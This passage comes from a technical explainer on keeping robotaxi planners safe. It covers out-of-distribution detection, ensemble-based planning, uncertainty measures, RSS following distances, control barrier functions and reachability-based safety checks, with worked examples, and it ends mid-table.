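The models scored much higher on Mapillary Vistas, a public collection of street images with fewer and more familiar categories. Gemini found 97.7% of the labelled objects, but 29% of its detections were wrong. GPT-4o found 92.2%, and 18% of its detections were wrong. In an ODD monitor, a false detection could make the car stop unnecessarily. The first test did not measure false detections, because each image had only one label and other detections might have been correct.

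Ünal and colleagues conclude that a recall of 0.73 is too low for a model to serve alone as an onboard ODD sensor. They recommend using the models away from the road, for example to check a route before service begins, when a person can correct mistakes. The test also does not examine some of the robotaxi's limits. It contains few night scenes, and classifying rain as moderate from a picture does not show whether it is falling at 7 or 8 mm/h.

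### Two ways to miss the edge

Suppose smoke from a burning building drifts across a street. The robotaxi's ODD has no condition for smoke, so if its five conditions still hold, the monitor will correctly report that the car is inside the ODD. More accurate sensors would not change that report, because the error is in the ODD's list of conditions.

A monitor trained to predict failures might react to smoke if the smoke affects one of the monitor's inputs and the simulations included something similar. An unfamiliarity score could also trigger an alarm. If neither method detects the smoke, the developer has to discover the problem through testing or experience and add smoke to the ODD definition.

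An ODD may exclude standing water, but the monitor can mistake a flooded underpass for wet asphalt. The vehicle then fails to detect that it has crossed a correctly written limit. A second type of sensor, a flood report or a more cautious threshold could help. An uncertainty estimate may not, because a model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. If the planner and monitor share a perception system, the planner may steer the vehicle into the water while the monitor reports that the road is clear.

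Rare conditions make the threshold hard to set. Suppose one road section in 10,000 is flooded, and a detector catches 95% of floods but raises a false alarm on 1% of dry sections. It will raise about 100 false alarms for each flood it detects. If the developer makes the detector less sensitive to avoid unnecessary stops, it will miss more floods. Requiring the same result from several camera images can remove random errors, but the detector will still miss a flood if a reflection makes the water look like asphalt in every image.

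## How can a planner tell that a situation is unlike its training data?

A planner cannot recognise an unfamiliar situation unless its developer adds a way to measure unfamiliarity. The usual tool is an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which scores how much a scene differs from the training data and raises an alarm above a threshold. Some detectors compare new camera images with training images. Others check whether several models produce similar plans, or use a language model to check whether the scene makes sense. All of them miss some dangerous scenes and flag some harmless ones. Because new scenes are rare, most alarms are false even if the detector does well in tests.

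### Scoring the image

Dario and colleagues distinguish changes in a scene's appearance (covariate shift) from changes in its content (semantic shift). For a robotaxi trained only in daylight, a familiar junction at dusk is a covariate shift, while a street parade is a semantic shift.

Simple statistics can detect some changes in appearance. For their runway study, Dario and colleagues measured the brightness, saturation, entropy and number of edges of every training image. Their detector flags a new image if any of these four properties falls among the most extreme training values, such as the outermost 1%. At that threshold, if the properties were independent, it would flag $1-0.99^4$, or about 3.9%, of ordinary images. It could still miss a flooded underpass whose brightness and edges look normal.

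To detect new content, many methods use a network's features, which are the numbers it computes from an image on the way to its answer. A common score is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$d(x)=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}$$

where $z$ contains the features of the new image, $\mu$ is their average over the training data, and $\Sigma$ describes how they varied. A deviation counts for more if the feature was usually steady. For a single feature, a deviation of 2 gives a distance of 4 if the standard deviation in training was 0.5, but only 1 if it was 2. Other detectors measure the distance to the nearest training examples, or draw boxes around groups of features from correct answers and flag anything outside every box.

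These methods can fail because a network may keep only the information that helped it during training. If water depth never affected the right answer in training, a flooded road can have almost the same features as a wet road, so the distance between them stays small.

A density model estimates how probable an image is under the training data and flags improbable ones. An autoencoder compresses the image into a short code and rebuilds it from that code. Because it was trained only on familiar images, a large difference between the original and the copy suggests something new. Both methods can confuse complexity with unfamiliarity. They may miss a smooth sheet of water because it is easy to predict and rebuild, and flag a row of trees on an ordinary street because it produces large errors.

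An alarm based on a network's features or outputs may mean that the input is new or that the network has made an error on a familiar one. Dario and colleagues therefore reserve the term out-of-distribution (OOD) for scores that use only the input and its surroundings. They class most published "OOD" methods as attempts to predict the model's errors. The distinction matters because an engineer might fix the problem of unfamiliar inputs by collecting more data, but would have to look elsewhere for the cause of errors on familiar ones.

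### Disagreement within an ensemble

Another approach is to train several models on the same task and measure how much they disagree. Training makes their outputs similar in familiar situations, but the outputs can differ elsewhere. Earlier researchers had used such ensembles to avoid dangerous actions in navigation. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) also used the disagreement to choose a better plan, a method they called robust imitative planning.

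Each model in the ensemble learns from a different random sample of the same human or simulated driving. Given a scene $x$, model $k$ estimates the likelihood $q_k(y\mid x)$ that an expert would drive trajectory $y$. The unfamiliarity score is the variance of the log-likelihoods across the models:

$$u(y)=\operatorname{Var}_k\left[\log q_k(y\mid x)\right]$$

A high variance means that the models disagree about whether an expert would choose this trajectory. The planner then has to combine their opinions. The worst-case version judges each trajectory by its lowest score and picks the trajectory whose lowest score is highest:

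$$y^*=\arg\max_y\left[\min_k \log q_k(y\mid x)+\log p(G\mid y)\right]$$

The last term favours trajectories that end near the goal $G$. A second version averages the models' scores instead of taking the minimum.

Suppose three models score three plans for an unfamiliar roundabout, and all the plans end equally close to the goal. These numbers are invented:

| Plan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Worst | Variance |
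|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut across the centre | −1 | −2 | −9 | −4.0 | −9 | 12.7 |
| Swing wide | −7 | −8 | −3 | −6.0 | −8 | 4.7 |
| Slow down and follow the kerb | −5 | −4 | −5 | −4.7 | −5 | 0.2 |

A planner with only model 1 would cut across the centre. The averaging version would do the same, because two models strongly favour that plan. The worst-case version would follow the kerb, the only plan to which no model assigns a very low probability.

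The example also shows a limit of the variance score. Following the kerb has a low variance, so it would raise no alarm even though every model gives it a low likelihood. If all three models gave every plan a score of −20, the variance would be zero. Models that learned the same wrong cue from their shared data could also all give a dangerous plan a high score.

### Results on unfamiliar roads

Filos and colleagues trained their planners on an automatic driver's trips in one simulated town, then tested them on CARNOVEL, their benchmark of road layouts missing from that town. DIM, an existing planner, uses a single model, while the best-case version of their own planner uses an ensemble and rates each plan by the highest score any model gives it.

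| Planner | Success on unusual turns | Success on hills | Success on roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model (DIM) | 74.3% | 70.0% | 20.0% |
| Ensemble, best case | 68.6% | 75.0% | 6.0% |
| Ensemble, average | 84.3% | 97.5% | 38.0% |
| Ensemble, worst case | 87.1% | 87.5% | 42.0% |

Using disagreement cautiously helped on all three kinds of road, but even the worst-case planner failed on most roundabout trips. Each result comes from only 40 to 70 runs, and the standard errors are large. The table therefore supports the advantage over a single model more strongly than it supports any ranking of the average and worst-case versions.

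In a separate test, Filos and colleagues collected, for each method, 50 scenes that led to a crash and recorded the score four seconds beforehand. The ensemble's variance was a useful warning, but DIM's estimate of how unlikely its plan was did not predict the crashes. Four seconds is about enough for a robotaxi travelling at 15 metres per second to brake to a halt, but the car in the previous section needed 20 seconds to reach a safe stopping place.

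The adaptive version, AdaRIP, queries an expert when the variance of its chosen plan exceeds a threshold. The car follows the expert's trajectory, adds it to its data and updates the models while driving. The developer sets the threshold on separate data to achieve a chosen rate of missed warnings. On the hardest CARNOVEL tasks, success improved with more demonstrations.

In those tests, CARLA's automatic driver was the expert and was always available. A robotaxi has nobody at the wheel, so the request would have to go to a remote operator. Filos and colleagues also warn that AdaRIP can forget earlier skills and needs many examples. Updating a planner on the road would also create a legal problem, because the UN paper on artificial intelligence described earlier rules out continuous learning in service.

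### Spread across candidate trajectories

Running several models takes extra computing power. A cheaper method uses the candidate trajectories that a single planner has already scored. Let the planner assign them probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, in descending order. Two measures of its uncertainty are

$$H=-\frac{1}{\ln n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\ln p_i, \qquad m=p_1-p_2$$

The entropy $H$ runs from 0, when one candidate has all the probability, to 1, when all are equally likely. The margin $m$ is the probability of the most likely candidate minus that of the next. Probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1% give an entropy of 0.10 and a margin of 0.97. Probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10% give an entropy of 0.86 and a margin of zero.

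A monitor would treat an even split in probability between two candidate paths as a warning, but both paths may be equally good ways around a parked van. Failing to flag an unfamiliar situation is more dangerous. A planner trained without any examples of flooding could assign 98% probability to driving through the water, because these probabilities only compare the candidate paths with one another.

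### Doubt about the road and the weather

SUPER-AD, the planner by Ryu and colleagues that avoids doubtful patches of road, predicts an average score and a spread for each type of surface on every patch. By sampling from these predictions, it estimates the probability $p$ that a car can drive there. It then combines $p$ with its ambiguity $H$ into a safety score:

$$H=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p), \qquad S=p(1-H)+0.5H$$

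$S$ is close to $p$ when the estimate is clear and moves towards 0.5 as the ambiguity grows. A patch with $p=0.99$ scores 0.95, one with $p=0.9$ scores 0.71, and one with $p=0.6$ scores 0.50. Each trajectory receives the lowest score along its path, so a direct route with one doubtful patch at 0.50 ranks below a detour that scores 0.71 throughout. The planner discards any path that crosses ground it classes as undrivable.

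A planner that avoids uncertainty may leave its lane to reach an area where it is less uncertain. Ryu and colleagues therefore train theirs to follow the lane centre whenever the human driver did. They report the best results at the time on the open-loop NAVSIM benchmark, including its two harder subsets.

SUPER-AD measures aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the scene or sensor, such as when glare hides the kerb. Ensembles are meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of training examples. A clear image of a flood can have low aleatoric uncertainty even if the training data included no floods, so SUPER-AD could confidently classify the water as road.

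Conditions in the written ODD can also help estimate how far to trust a model. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, start from a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and trace the conditions that could contribute to it, including rain, fog, light and speed. A Bayesian network combines current measurements of these conditions with evidence about the model, its data and its testing, and gives an expected level of safety and a variance.

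For example, suppose tests show that a pedestrian detector works 99% of the time in light rain, 95% in moderate rain and 80% in heavy rain. If the rain sensor gives probabilities of 20%, 70% and 10% for these conditions, the expected reliability is

$$0.2\times0.99+0.7\times0.95+0.1\times0.80=0.943$$

Unlike a simple check of the operational design domain (ODD), this method shows that confidence should fall before the rain reaches a written limit. But it would not react to smoke unless the developer had included smoke in the network.

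Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrate the method on an object detector for automated parking, so they have not yet shown that it is useful for an urban planner. They also use decision trees to refine the limits from simulation records, but some of the results are odd. If fog is measured as visibility in metres, as they define it, one pair of rules accepts heavy rain when visibility is below about 2,600 metres but not above that. The tree may have learned a quirk of the simulated data, so an engineer should check such limits before using them.

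### Asking a language model

Some scenes contain only familiar objects in a strange arrangement, such as traffic lights on the back of a lorry. A detector that looks for new objects may find nothing unusual, but a language model with general knowledge might infer that these lights do not control the junction.

AESOP, published by Sinha and colleagues in 2024, uses language models in two stages. *AutoAgent0*, a paper from October 2026, describes a version adapted for driving. A small model turns a written description of the scene into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares this with stored examples of ordinary scenes. If the new scene is too different, a larger model chooses whether to continue or head for a stopping area. While the larger model runs, the planner tries to keep to a path that allows either choice, so that the car can still stop once the result arrives.

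This approach depends on an accurate description and a sensible judgement. In one *AutoAgent0* test, the language model Qwen3.5-9B misjudged the drivable area, which side to pass on and the movement of a vehicle blocking the road. The car collided and ran out of time. GPT-6 Astra also misjudged the vehicle's movement, but it braked and waited, then corrected itself and passed safely.

### Three monitors around one planner

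The *AutoAgent0* paper tests these ideas on SparseDriveV2, a planner that scores candidate trajectories. One of the systems, a spread monitor, gives equal weight to the entropy and margin of the best 32 candidates. It requests braking after three high readings in a row and a full stop if the warning persists.

The paper's own system, also called AutoAgent0, checks candidate trajectories whether or not the planner shows uncertainty. A separate perception system lists the objects around the car, and a rule-based program tests each trajectory for problems such as collisions and leaving the road. If none passes, a vision-language model selects from a library of 15 manoeuvres, such as waiting, reversing or passing on the left. Ordinary code computes the trajectory for that manoeuvre, and the rule-based program checks it. If the program rejects it, the model receives the reason and can choose again,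 up to three calls in total. If all of these fail, the car brakes.

The main comparison covers 160 Fail2Drive routes, with one run on each:

| System added to SparseDriveV2 | Success on familiar routes | Success on changed routes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 52.5% | 63.8% |
| Spread monitor | 60.0% | 32.5% | 46.3% |
| AESOP, adapted | 52.5% | 45.0% | 48.8% |
| AESOP, with AutoAgent0's manoeuvres | 62.5% | 60.0% | 61.3% |
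| AutoAgent0 | 82.5% | 85.0% | 83.8% |

The spread monitor made the planner less successful on both kinds of route. In one case, the monitor gave no warning as animals crossed the road. In another, it gave a warning before the vehicle hit a pedestrian, but the warning did not last for the three updates needed to trigger braking. The planner's average driving score, which gives credit for partial progress, rose slightly with the monitor, from 66.7 to 67.6. The monitor may therefore have made some trips safer while preventing others from finishing.

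The comparison measures more than detection. For all the alternatives to AutoAgent0, a correction took effect only if it passed the rule-based checks and scored higher than the original plan, so a correct warning could still have no effect. The adapted AESOP also did much better with more manoeuvres to choose from, even though its anomaly detection method had not changed.

AutoAgent0 also improved other planners. On the full set of changed routes, it raised UniAD's success rate from 27.6% to 69.0% and BridgeDrive's from 75.0% to 85.3%. On the photorealistic NavSafe-∞ benchmark, it raised DiffusionDrive's score from 21.0% to 52.3%.

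Further tests with SparseDriveV2 show that performance depends heavily on how the car responds to a warning. Adding only the rule-based checks reduced collisions from 0.445 to 0.095 per route, but overall success fell from 63.4% to 60.0% because braking was the car's only response to a rejected plan. Better perception raised success to 74.0%, and the recovery manoeuvres raised it to 83.4%. With perfect information from the simulator, it reached 90.3%.

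AutoAgent0's perception system had extra training on more than 4,300 labelled CARLA scenes to recognise pedestrians and stationary obstacles. The tests do not measure the benefit of this training separately from the rest of AutoAgent0, so some of the gain may come from making hazards more familiar to the perception system.

Slow responses are another obstacle to using the system on a real street. A typical request took 4.7 seconds with Claude Opus 5, the language model used in the main tests, and 8.9 seconds with Qwen3.5-9B. The simulator paused while it waited for a recovery decision, but a real car moving at 15 metres per second would travel about 70 metres in 4.7 seconds, so something faster would have to control it in the meantime.

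### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an OOD detector checks the scene ten times a second and raises a false alarm on only 0.1% of ordinary frames. It performs 36,000 checks an hour, so it raises

$$36{,}000\times0.001=36$$

false alarms an hour. A detector that flagged 3.9% of ordinary frames, like the one based on four image properties, would raise about 1,400.

As with the floods in the previous section, rarity makes most alarms false. If one frame in 100,000 is truly novel and the detector catches 95% of these, the share of alarms that are real is

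$$\frac{0.95\times0.00001}{0.95\times0.00001+0.001\times0.99999}\approx0.0094$$

or just under 1%. For half of its alarms to be real, it would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 105,000 frames. Each car would then have a false alarm about every three hours, and a fleet of 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day would still have around 3,400 a day.

Real frames are not independent, because a novel event such as a parade stays in view for many frames. If each event lasts ten seconds, or 100 frames, a rate of one novel frame in 100,000 means one event every 278 hours. The system has several chances to detect each event, but a misleading reflection can also cause a long run of false alarms.

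Developers often add a persistence filter, which responds only after several alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, requiring three in a row would reduce them from 36 an hour to about one every 28,000 hours. But if each false alarm had an 80% chance of being followed by another on the next check, the 36 alarms would form about seven runs an hour, and between four and five of those would reach three alarms and pass the filter.

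The filter, which requires three alarms in a row, also misses some real events. If the detector has a 95% chance of catching each novel frame, independently of the others, it has only an 86% chance of catching three particular frames in a row. A longer event gives the detector more chances, but one that lasts two frames can never trigger a response. Waiting for the third alarm adds 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 15 metres per second travels three metres. Waiting for ten alarms adds 0.9 seconds and more than 13 metres. The delay may be acceptable for a parade far down the road, but not for a child running out between parked cars.

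A developer can make false alarms less disruptive by having the car respond mildly at first. For example, it might slow a little after one alarm and look for a place to stop only if the alarm persists. Frequent slowing would still annoy passengers and could surprise the driver behind.

### Unfamiliar scenes and dangerous ones

Even a perfect measure of unfamiliarity would not predict when a planner will fail, because some unfamiliar things are harmless. A bus with a new advertisement may look unlike anything in the training data, but the planner only has to recognise it as a bus. An alarm for every harmless novelty, such as the roadside distractions in Fail2Drive, would cause needless braking.

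Familiar-looking scenes can also be dangerous. PlanT 2.0 failed at construction sites without cones. These scenes contained no new object, so a detector might have scored them as fairly ordinary.

It is therefore better to judge a monitor by how well it catches the planner's mistakes than by how well it recognizes new scenes. For runway detection, Dario and colleagues count the dangerous images that a monitor rejects, the dangerous ones it accepts and the safe ones it rejects. An equivalent test for a robotaxi would have to include the car's response to each alarm, because a warning can come too late to help.

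### Can a detector learn to recognise every kind of novelty?

A detector learns from familiar data, but it has to recognise unfamiliar data that it has never seen. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extending a conference paper from 2022, asked when this is possible in principle. They write a detector's overall error as

$$R^\alpha(h)=(1-\alpha)R^{\text{in}}(h)+\alpha R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

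where $R^{\text{in}}$ is the error of detector $h$ on familiar data, $R^{\text{out}}$ its error on novel data, and $\alpha$ the share of data that is novel. Detection is learnable if, as the amount of familiar data grows, some training method is sure to approach the lowest error that its type of detector can achieve. The guarantee must hold for every combination of familiar and novel data under consideration.

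Fang and colleagues proved that no training method can learn to detect novel data well for all possible combinations of familiar and novel data, unless the choice of detectors is trivial. One reason is that familiar and novel data can overlap. Suppose a camera produces the same grey image in fog, which is in the training data, and in smoke, which is not. Accepting all these images as familiar gives an error of 10% if 10% of them come from smoke, but 90% if 90% do, in which case rejecting them would be much better. The training data contains only fog in both cases, so it gives the method no basis for choosing between accepting and rejecting them.

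Removing the overlap does not always solve the problem. If the number of possible inputs is infinite, any training set leaves gaps between its examples, and novel scenes may lie in those gaps. Fang and colleagues found that, for detectors built from standard fully connected neural networks, learning is possible without overlap only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

Digital images meet that condition, but this helps little in practice. A one-megapixel colour image with eight bits per channel contains 24 million bits, so the number of possible images has more than seven million digits. Another of their theorems shows that, even with finite inputs, a detector that only labels inputs as familiar or novel needs a model flexible enough to represent almost every possible rule.

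A more useful result applies when there are only finitely many familiar distributions, such as when a developer has a fixed collection of data sets. Detection is then learnable if and only if a single rule can come close to the lowest possible error on both the familiar data and every kind of novel data that might appear with it. This is more plausible when novel images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. City streets often present harder cases, such as deep water that looks like wet asphalt. Fang and colleagues conclude that developers should design different detectors for different situations rather than expect one to work everywhere.

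Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach a less pessimistic conclusion by relaxing the definition of learnability. The strict (uniform) definition requires the same amount of data to be enough in every case. If the amount can vary by case, several of the negative results become positive. But a developer who does not know what kind of novelty the car will meet may not know how much data is enough.

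A developer can choose novel situations, such as floods, smoke and parades, and measure how well a detector recognises each one. Good results would support using the detector for those situations, but would be weak evidence that it would recognise one that nobody thought to test.

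## How can a learned planner's trajectories be kept within safe limits?

A developer can add a safety filter, which checks each trajectory from the learned planner and alters or replaces any that breaks a stated condition. The condition may be a minimum following distance, a speed limit that falls as an obstacle gets closer, a guaranteed chance to stop, or a traffic rule. Developers can also build limits into the planner itself. In simulation, filters have prevented many collisions, but some also stopped cars that could safely have continued. Several filters come with mathematical proofs, but each proof depends on an assumption about the road, the brakes or other road users, and doesn't apply where that assumption is false.

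### A planner and a checker

In a robotaxi, the learned planner proposes a trajectory and a checker tests it. If the trajectory fails, the car carries out a backup, usually braking. The checker can be much simpler than the planner because it does not have to plan maneuvers such as overtaking a bus. This basic design is older than learned driving. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the Simplex architecture, which co-author Lui Sha pioneered for control systems. In that architecture, a complex controller runs the system, and a simple backup that engineers can verify takes over when the system approaches an unsafe state.

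Bansal and colleagues add a second attempt. When a plan fails, the checker sends the planner the condition that it broke, such as the position of an obstacle, and asks for another plan. If $a_M$ is the first plan, $\hat a_M$ the second and $a_{\text{safe}}$ the backup, the car carries out

$$a^*=\begin{cases}a_M & \text{if } a_M \text{ passes}\\ \hat a_M & \text{if } a_M \text{ fails and } \hat a_M \text{ passes}\\ a_{\text{safe}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

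They prove that $a^*$ is always safe. The proof is short, because the planner's own plans reach the road only after passing the check, and the backup is safe by assumption. It rests on three assumptions:

- The check never passes an unsafe action.
- The car starts in a situation from which the backup has a safe action, and that action always leads to another such situation.
- The safety software is operating within the limits for which it is valid.

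*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls a set of situations with the second property control-invariant. A car travelling at 15 metres per second (m/s), five metres from a wall, has not hit anything yet, but it is outside any such set because it cannot stop in time. The third assumption is in effect an ODD condition. None of the three assumptions concerns the planner's training, so the proof holds even for a very bad planner.

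### Responsibility-sensitive safety

The checker still needs a definition of "safe". Mobileye, a driving-technology company, proposed one called responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017). RSS puts five common-sense rules into mathematical form. A car should not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It should take care where visibility is poor, and avoid any accident it can avoid without causing another. The aim is that the car never causes an accident. It cannot avoid every accident, because a car surrounded by others cannot stop one from swerving into it.

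For the first rule, the worst case is that the car in front brakes hard while the car behind is still accelerating. The minimum following distance is

$$d_{\min}=\max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho a)^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right\}$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the rear car's response time, and $a$ is its maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at $b_r$ or harder, and the front car brakes at no more than $b_f$.

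Suppose the robotaxi follows another car, both at 15 m/s. Its response time is 0.5 seconds, it may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² before it responds, and the front car may brake at up to 8 m/s². On a dry road the robotaxi can brake at 6 m/s², and on a wet one at 4 m/s²:

| | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered during the response | 7.75 m | 7.75 m |
| Plus braking distance from 16 m/s | 21.33 m | 32.00 m |
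| Minus the front car's stopping distance | 14.06 m | 14.06 m |
| **Minimum following distance** | **15.0 m** | **25.7 m** |

The front car's braking stays at 8 m/s² in the wet column because the robotaxi cannot detect how good that car's tyres are or whether it is on a drier patch. If water reduced both cars' braking by a third, 18.7 metres would be enough.

If the gap becomes too short, the robotaxi must make the "proper response". It may continue as before for at most the response time, then must brake at $b_r$ or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which formally verifies RSS, describes this as a control envelope. While the gap is safe, the planner may accelerate or brake freely within the car's physical limits.

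The proof is by induction. The gap has to become unsafe before a collision can happen, and at that moment there is just enough room for the proper response to prevent one. The same argument applies the next time the gap becomes unsafe.

If the checker assumes dry braking on the wet road, it will accept a gap of 15 metres. If the front car then brakes as hard as the formula allows, the robotaxi will hit it at about 9 m/s (21 miles an hour), even while following the proper response exactly. The proof is valid, but it does not apply to a road on which the robotaxi brakes at 4 m/s².

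So the filter's safety depends on an assumption about the ODD. The robotaxi's written ODD allows rain of up to 7.6 millimetres an hour and has no condition for tyre grip. Its developer would have to show that the car can brake at 4 m/s² or harder on every road and in all the rain the ODD permits, or add grip to the ODD and have the monitor estimate it. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) adds that hills, bends, overheated or worn brakes, and spilled cargo also affect braking. The proof also depends on how other road users behave. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) notes that all traffic participants must satisfy certain constraints.

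Koopman and colleagues, whose work Intel supported, also found a flaw in the formula. It compares only where the two vehicles stop, so it can miss a collision before they stop. Suppose the rear car travels at 20 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², while a lorry in front travels at 15 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². With the same response time and acceleration as before, the formula gives a safe distance of 9.7 metres. But the distance between them shrinks by up to 11.3 metres before the car becomes slower than the lorry, so they can collide. The paper gives a corrected formula for such cases.

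### The cost of assuming the worst

A developer could avoid most of these problems by assuming the worst conditions everywhere, but the car would then keep gaps that people wouldn't accept on a dry road. In an example by Koopman and colleagues, both cars travel at 25 m/s and the front car can brake at up to 1 g (9.8 m/s²). The rear car needs a gap of 40.5 metres if it can brake at 0.6 g or better, but 695 metres on ice, where it may manage only 0.05 g.

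Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that assuming harder braking by the front car covers more real situations but makes the car behind more defensive. In the extreme, the car behind treats every vehicle ahead as stationary, which would raise the robotaxi's dry-road following distance from 15.0 to 29.1 metres. They want regulators to set reasonable values, which could differ for wet or icy roads.

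Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the ODD into small regions, or micro-ODDs, each with its own limits on grip, slope and other factors. The robotaxi could have a dry-road micro-ODD with a 15.0-metre distance and a wet-road one with a 25.7-metre distance. The car would switch between them as conditions changed, and could enter a more cautious one on a near-freezing bridge before its sensors detected any ice. Each proof would hold within its micro-ODD, but all the uncertainty would move to the choice of micro-ODD. A car that chose "dry" on a wet road would still have the 21-mile-an-hour collision. I think the division is still worthwhile, because a developer can test how often the car chooses wrongly.

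### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function limits how quickly a car may approach danger. The developer chooses a function $h$ that is positive when the car is safe and zero at the limit, such as the distance to an obstacle minus a margin. The filter then finds the control $u$ closest to the planner's choice $u_{\text{nom}}$ that keeps $h$ from falling too fast:

$$u^*=\arg\min_u \|u-u_{\text{nom}}\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u)\ge-\alpha\,h(x)$$

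The closer the car is to the limit, the more slowly $h$ is allowed to fall, so $h$ never reaches zero. If the planner's choice already meets this condition, the filter does not change it.

Suppose a stationary lorry blocks the robotaxi's lane, and $h$ is the distance to it minus five metres. With $\alpha=0.4$ per second, the condition becomes $v\le0.4h$. A car travelling at 15 m/s can hold its speed until $h$ is 37.5 metres. When $h$ is 20 metres, the limit is 8 m/s. Following the limit requires braking at $0.4v$, which is 6 m/s² at first and less as the car slows. If the wet road allows only 4 m/s², the developer has to reduce $\alpha$ to about 0.27, and the car has to start braking when $h$ is 56 metres. This filter therefore depends on the same assumption about grip as RSS.

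The choice of $h$ also affects how cautious the car is. If a check drew a circle around each car, two 4.8-metre cars side by side in 3.5-metre lanes would fail it, although the gap between them may be more than 1.5 metres. *PC-Diffuser* (Ku and Lyu, 2026) instead measures the distance between the cars' lengthwise centrelines, rather than between their centre points.

Ku and Lyu prove that their filter always has a safe speed to choose, but the proof assumes that the car can change speed instantly, and its expression for the change in $h$ includes only the car's own motion. Under these assumptions, standing still always counts as safe. In traffic, a car needs room to stop, and another driver can still hit it after it has stopped.

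*A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) tested a filter of this type on a planner that had received too little reinforcement learning to drive well. Over five 30-second runs in each of four simulated scenarios, the planner averaged 28.6, 26.2, 11.0 and 7.0 collisions without the filter and none with it.

### A stopping trajectory in reserve

Another kind of check works out everywhere that other road users could be. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, demonstrated it in test drives with an automated vehicle. If $Y_0(t)$ is the area that the car could occupy at time $t$, and $Y_i(t)$ the area that road user $i$ could occupy, the plan is safe if

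$$Y_0(t)\cap Y_i(t)=\varnothing \quad\text{for every } i \text{ and every } t \text{ in the plan}$$

A pedestrian who walks at up to 2 m/s could be anywhere within an area of about 13 square metres after one second, and 113 square metres after three. The areas for pedestrians on a busy pavement soon cover the road, so a check that looked far ahead would reject almost every plan.

The solution is to require only that the car can always stop. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes the procedure:

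1. Start from a safe state, with a verified stopping trajectory in reserve.
2. When the planner proposes a new trajectory, check that the car can drive the first part of it and then still stop safely.
3. If so, drive the first part and keep the new stopping trajectory in reserve.
4. If not, adjust the proposal. If no adjustment passes, follow the stopping trajectory from the previous cycle.

By induction, the car always has a verified way to stop, and it needs to look ahead only for as long as stopping takes. Gentle braking is more comfortable but takes longer, so the areas around other road users grow larger and the check rejects more plans.

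*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) describes another design, in which every behaviour the car can choose, such as following a lane, supplies both a planned trajectory and a fail-safe one. The checker tests the fail-safe trajectory against the worst that other road users could do.

Pek, Koschi and Althoff argue in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* that each plan should be checked during the drive because there are too many traffic situations to verify beforehand. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020) reports a test on critical city scenes recorded in real traffic, in which the car executed only safe trajectories even when the planner ignored other road users.

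*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* promises only "legal safety", which means that the car never causes an accident as long as other people obey the traffic rules. This promise may not cover a child who runs into the road. Without such a limit, however, the checker would have to allow for any oncoming car swerving across the road, and the robotaxi could hardly move. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a study looking at new algorithm*, the transport researcher Benjamin Heydecker noted another limit, that the method ensures collision-free travel "in certain specified road and traffic environments".

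### Traffic rules as formulas and rankings

A car can avoid every collision and still break the law or leave its ODD. Temporal logic lets a developer write rules about what must hold over time. The operator $\mathbf G$ means "at all times" and $\mathbf F$ means "at some time". The robotaxi's speed limit in moderate rain becomes

$$\mathbf G\,(r\ge2.5 \Rightarrow v\le30)$$

with the rain rate $r$ in millimetres an hour and the speed $v$ in miles an hour. A program can also measure how nearly a trajectory breaks a rule. If the planned speeds in moderate rain are 28, 29 and 31 miles an hour, the smallest margin is $30-31=-1$, so the trajectory fails.

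A rule that the car must stop within 20 seconds of leaving its ODD is harder to check:

$$\mathbf G\,(\text{exit}\Rightarrow\mathbf F_{[0,20]}\,\text{stopped})$$

A trajectory that covers only five seconds may end before the stop, so the checker also needs a longer stopping trajectory in reserve.

*SanDRA* (2025) combines rules with reachable sets to check driving decisions from a language model. The system tries possible actions in order until it can verify one as safe. It first removes states in which the car could collide, and can then remove those that break a formal version of the safe-distance rule. The collision check covers a range of movements by the car in front, while the rule check uses only its most likely movement.

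Sometimes every trajectory breaks a rule. A ranked rulebook deals with this by putting the rules in order of importance. It compares trajectories on the most important rule first, and uses the next rule only to break a tie. Suppose the robotaxi detects standing water too late to stop before it. The rules, from most to least important, are to avoid collisions, standing water, solid lines and delay. The numbers are invented:

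| Trajectory | Collisions | Distance in water | Time across a solid line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0 | 40 m | 0 s | 0 s |
| Stop in the lane | 0 | 6 m | 0 s | 300 s |
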